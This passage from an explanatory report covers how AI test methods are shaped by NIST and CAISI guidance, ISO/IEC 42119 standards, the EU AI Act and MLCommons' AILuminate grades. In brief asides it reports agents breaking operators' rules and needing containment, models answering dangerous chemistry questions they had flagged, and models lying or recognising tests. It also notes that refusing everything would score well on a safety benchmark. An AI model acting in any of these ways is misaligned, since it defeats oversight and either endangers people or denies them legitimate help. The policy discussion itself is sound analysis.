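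These changes haven't appeared in official guidance either. The Network's document contains no advice on testing for discrimination, even where it discusses hiring. There it suggests only that a company might set up a hiring tool to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out unqualified ones, depending on its business goals.

### Letting organisations design their own tests

In August 2026, NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which helps organisations design tests around their own needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A "TEVV-Athlon" is a set of test events, and the tools for running them, that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

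Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, names the framework's four stages. The accountancy firm might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The firm decides that it wants to pay suppliers correctly while saving its bookkeepers time.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses to measure wrong payments and hours saved, then prepares a test on old invoices and a two-week trial in the office.
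3. **Apply and measure.** It runs both.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It combines the results and asks whether they answer its original question. If the model made few mistakes but the bookkeepers spent longer checking its work, the firm may decide not to use it.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST also runs shared tests in its AITE programme, which uses the same hidden data for every model. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that the metrics and scoring are also the same.

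Shared tests let people compare models, and a developer can't adjust the questions to suit its own product. But AITE's first tests are little use to the accountancy firm, because none of them resembles checking invoices. A test built around the firm's own invoices is much more relevant, but other companies can't easily compare their results with the firm's. The results are also less trustworthy as advertising, because a company that designs, runs and grades its own test can make it too easy without meaning to.

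A buyer can use shared test results to choose a few candidates, then run a trial on her own work to decide which one to buy. A housing agency could use the framework to build a test for discrimination, though the agency would decide whether to do so.

### What the Network leaves out

The Network's document mostly covers question-and-answer capability tests that a program or language model can grade. It excludes tests of agents, traits and safeguards, as well as uplift studies and assessments that need specialist judgement. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it is much less useful for the final stage of NIST's draft.

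The gap on agents is easier to fill. The Network points readers to several other documents, including NIST's draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, and many of its own practices also work for agents. Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, have also published ten voluntary practices for when an agent breaks its operators' rules during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, these include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

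For traits, the Network names no other guidance. An evaluator who wants to test honesty can use its advice on reading transcripts and on models that recognise a test, but has to be careful with its advice on elicitation. Improving a prompt gives a better idea of what a model can do on tasks such as maths problems. But if an evaluator improves a prompt until the model stops lying, the result mainly shows that the prompt works, not how the model behaves with the prompts that customers write. Evaluators need separate guidance on which prompts and situations to sample.

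### Who takes part, and what guidance can change

Outsiders can see only part of how this guidance gets written. CAISI invited comments from anyone but didn't plan to publish them. The Princeton and civil-rights comments are known because their authors released them, and they may not be typical. If CAISI published the comments with a final version and explained why it accepted or rejected the main requests, readers could judge whether companies had more influence than other groups.

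NIST also runs an AI consortium, which had grown to about 280 members by the time NIST reorganised it in 2026. NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's new task groups will write templates for documenting tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

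Companies also sometimes build tests with the government. Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, and that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because models overfit to widely shared tests, so that research finding affected an official benchmark without first going through guidance.

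China and India aren't members of the Network. Members can still test Chinese models, especially those anyone can download, but Chinese developers have less reason to follow advice their government didn't help write.

Staff changes could also slow the work. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give the centre more influence over AI decisions, but it could also leave fewer experienced people to finish its drafts.

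Voluntary guidance is most likely to help testers who already want to do good work but don't know how. A new testing company can follow the Network's steps without reading 27 papers. Guidance does much less to get developers to disclose embarrassing information. For example, none of the 12 system cards that Angulo and colleagues checked fully reported an elicitation budget.

Large customers, such as government agencies, can make voluntary testing guidance binding on their suppliers by writing it into contracts. CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, plan to write guidelines and checklists for agencies that want to test AI tools before using them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate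 AI systems.

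## How test methods enter formal standards and European law

Test methods can also gain legal weight through formal standards. A formal standard is a document that experts draft and a recognised standards body publishes after national members have had a say. Standards are usually voluntary, but in the European Union, following certain ones makes it much easier for a company to show that its product obeys the law. So it matters who writes the standards on AI testing, and whether those standards prescribe particular benchmarks or only good ways of choosing and running them.

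### The international and European committees

SC 42 is the international committee and belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, lists the testing of AI systems as part of its work. The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It writes standards mainly to support EU law and can adopt international standards that suit that purpose. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

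International standards don't always suit EU law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects the people affected. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI may worry most about hiring someone unsuitable. The Act also protects good applicants whom the software rejects, and a test designed for the employer might not count those rejections.

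### From proposal to publication

At ISO, a country or another member proposes a standard, the committee registers a project, experts draft the text, national bodies comment and vote, and ISO publishes the result. A government's own test methods can enter this process. Singapore recently proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that the proposed standard builds on AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, and on IMDA's starter kit for testing applications based on language models.

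Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, the first day of an SC 42 meeting there with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, according to InDiplomacy (2026). By June, ISO had registered the project and a working group had prepared a draft. The later stages are slower. ISO (2025) held the vote on the final draft of another part of the series from 9 June to 4 August 2025 and published it in November.

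The European process has six steps, which Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe in a guide updated in 2025:

1. The Commission asks the standards organisations for a standard.
2. Experts in JTC 21 draft it.
3. National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
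6. The Commission checks it against the request and the law, and may then cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard its special legal effect. JTC 21 missed the original delivery date of 30 April 2025, and in October CEN and CENELEC decided to let it skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. In that case, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A researcher who finds a flaw in a test method during the enquiry might therefore see the method published with that flaw. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

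Academics and institute staff can join the drafting through their national standards body, which usually charges a fee. CEN and CENELEC don't pay experts for their time, and Pouget and colleagues note that funding for academics and civil-society groups is limited. Experts also can't reveal what is in a working draft, so a benchmark researcher can't ask colleagues online to check it.

There are easier ways to take part, although they probably give less influence. SC 42 holds workshops with outside speakers, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 says these have led to several new projects. In Europe, people and organisations in member countries can comment during the enquiry without joining a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Some organisations also have partner or liaison status. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*,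 adamleonsmith counts 17 of them in JTC 21, including trade unions and equality bodies.

Outsiders still have trouble finding out who shaped a standard. Questions about the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21 led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

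### What the testing standards contain

The main international series on AI testing is ISO/IEC 42119. The parts below are technical specifications, a type of document ISO often uses for subjects that are still developing.

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final production in June 2026 |
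| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project in August 2026 |
| 8 | Generative systems that answer text prompts with text | Approved project with a working draft in June 2026 |

Part 2 adapts an existing series on software testing to AI. Its summary from ISO (2025) describes a risk-based approach, in which testers first work out what could go wrong and then choose techniques that would reveal it. For example, an accountancy firm worried about paying the wrong supplier would start with tests of supplier names and bank details instead of general arithmetic. Part 3 covers ways to check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, including formal methods (mathematical checks), simulation and evaluation (ISO, 2025).

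Part 7, on red teaming, has moved slowly. SC 42 registered it in April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from ISS, Serbia's standards body. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item sixteen months later. Part 8, the most relevant to language-model benchmarks, will cover how to assess quality, including safety, and how to analyse and document the results.

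A separate project, ISO/IEC TR 42106, deals with benchmarking directly. A draft from BIS, India's standards body, that appears to belong to this project aims to examine whether benchmarks could use different grades depending on how complex a system is and where people use it. On its sales page, *ISO/IEC TR 42106*, iTeh Standards promotes the document as support for "certifiable benchmarks", which seems premature for a report on whether graded benchmarks are feasible.

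The most relevant European draft covers accuracy and robustness, but its status is unclear. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) numbers it 18229-2 and records that comments closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité listed 18229-2 as a transparency standard and didn't include a general accuracy standard among the major projects. JTC 21 may have renumbered the draft or moved its contents. Portail Qualité does list a draft on evaluating computer vision and a published quality-management standard, EN 18286:2026. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its compliance work, so it's a poor substitute for a standard on measuring accuracy.

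### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a general pass mark or name a benchmark.

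According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, the Commission should encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for AI, working with organisations such as benchmarking authorities and authorities on metrology, the science of measurement. The recital compares the task to EU rules on weighing machines. Article 15 of the AI Act contains a similar instruction. But the Commission only has to encourage this work "as appropriate", so nobody has a duty to produce a benchmark by a given date.

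Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission adopted its request for them in May 2023, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects. A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities and courts presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may instead use its own method, but must then show that the method is adequate.

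The presumption covers only those requirements, so if the company follows a standard on accuracy, it still has to deal with bias and human oversight. JRC also points out that a document containing only recommendations can't give the presumption. The parts of the ISO series that offer guidance would need firm requirements before they could do so in Europe.

The JRC expects the accuracy standard to focus on methods. No standard could set the right metric and threshold for every high-risk system, so it should give criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and specify the evidence a company must keep. These criteria matter because accuracy alone can hide serious failures. If 100 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone is 90% accurate but finds none of the suitable applicants. A useful standard would also require the company to report how many suitable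 applicants its software rejects.

The EU postponed the rules that the standards were meant to explain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, cites delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

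These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if a standard is late again. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, which would leave less than a year before the first deadline for the Commission to cite it and for companies to adapt. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. A medical-device maker, for example, could then avoid running two similar sets of tests.

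### Rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's standards request doesn't cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 nevertheless requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For now, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides most of the detail. It sets out which risks to consider and requires rigorous evaluations with three qualities.

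*Internal validity* means the result is correct for the test the company ran. A leaked answer key or a faulty grader undermines it. *External validity* means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A cyber test run in a weak harness could lack external validity, because a skilled attacker would use a better harness. *Reproducibility* means someone else can repeat the test and get consistent results, which requires a record of the model version, prompts, settings and code.

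It can be hard to make a test internally valid, realistic and repeatable all at once. Keeping items secret protects internal validity but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test. Giving an independent tester confidential access helps with this problem. Live websites make a test more realistic, but they may change before anyone repeats it, and saving copies of them helps.

Reproducibility also needs a precise definition, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest defining it as stability of the measured properties under controlled variation. For example, two laboratories might each test a model on 400 randomly chosen tasks of a kind it solves 80% of the time. Each score would have a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the two scores could easily differ by 5 points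 by chance. A standard would therefore reject sound tests if it required identical scores, and would accept almost any test if it allowed a 20-point difference.

Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a cited standard. The 2026 regulation confirms that codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity, although providers can show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

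The Joint Research Centre, which supplies some of the science behind these rules, has published six studies with methods and benchmarks for general-purpose models. These could influence how the Commission enforces the Act, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. Researchers at the centre also wrote *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of the criticisms of benchmarks. Such studies can help the Commission judge whether a company's evaluation is sound, but they don't bind companies and haven't gone through the votes that a standard requires.

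### AILuminate's hidden prompts and grades

AILuminate is one complete test that a standard could adopt. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, released the first version in December 2024. It presents AILuminate as an industry standard, but that doesn't make it an ISO or European standard.

The benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives unsafe replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on one set of about 12,000 prompts, while MLCommons keeps a second set of similar size hidden for official tests. A group of language models judges the replies. The chatbot receives one of five grades, based mostly on how it compares with a reference built from openly available models. The values in the last column apply if the reference gives unsafe replies to 2% of the prompts.

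| Grade | Rule | Unsafe replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% unsafe | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Over 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

Buyers can understand these grades without knowing statistics, and MLCommons can make the test stricter by choosing a better reference. If the reference rate fell to 1%, an unchanged chatbot with 2.5% unsafe replies would drop from "good" to "fair". The scale then stays current as chatbots improve, but buyers can't compare grades from different years unless they know which reference each grade used.

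Awarding the top grade also requires a very accurate judge. On 12,000 prompts, "excellent" allows fewer than 12 unsafe replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 500, a perfectly safe chatbot would get 24 flags and miss the grade. A chatbot that refused every request would do very well, since AILuminate measures safety and not usefulness.

When only the developer can run the system, the hidden prompts still reach the developer's servers, as with other private tests. MLCommons has worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese-language version of AILuminate, which could help its methods enter ISO's work. But the published scope of Part 8 describes methods and doesn't mention AILuminate.

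### Should a standard name the test?

If a standard names one benchmark and one pass mark, buyers can compare products directly, and a small company knows exactly what to do. Singapore similarly argues that the standardised testing it proposes would make results more comparable and easier to reproduce. Companies that choose their own tests can choose flattering ones, as in the hiring example. Bisconti and Galisai add that without a shared method, every assessor has to interpret a different kind of evidence.

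Fixed tests work well in some fields. Pouget and colleagues give the example of a limit on lead in food, which a laboratory can check by testing a sample. A manufacturer that knows the limit can't easily lower the reading without removing lead, but a developer who knows an AI benchmark can often raise the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure. A legal advantage for passing would give developers another reason to do so.

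AI benchmarks also become obsolete faster than committees can replace them. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted 14 months, and OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. Europe's quality-management standard appeared about three years after the Commission requested it. A standard that named a leading benchmark could easily come out after the benchmark had become useless, and companies would still have to pass that benchmark until the committee agreed on a replacement.

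A standard for test methods lasts longer than one that sets the questions, because advice on drawing a representative sample or checking a grader still applies when models improve. But vague advice would change little. Bean and colleagues found gaps in statistics, and Angulo and colleagues found gaps in reporting. These are good reasons to make a standard strict about both, but they don't show that everyone should use the same questions.

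Bisconti and Galisai propose a general standard that describes methods and the evidence to keep, with each sector adding its own metrics and limits. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. This division is sensible, partly because a limit can last much longer than the test items. A hospital can keep the same limit on missed tumours even if a new model has memorised last year's scans. However, Bisconti and Galisai argue for this approach without testing it in an experiment, and someone still has to write the sector standards, which could be late too.

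The most practical compromise is for a standard to set the method, the reporting rules and, if a sector can agree on one, the limit, while a separate organisation maintains the test items. The standard could require hidden items, regular audits and a rule for retiring tests that are no longer useful. That organisation would then have great influence over which products reach the market, without the national votes that a standard normally needs. Companies and the public would have to know who pays it, who can see the hidden items, and how to challenge a wrong answer key.
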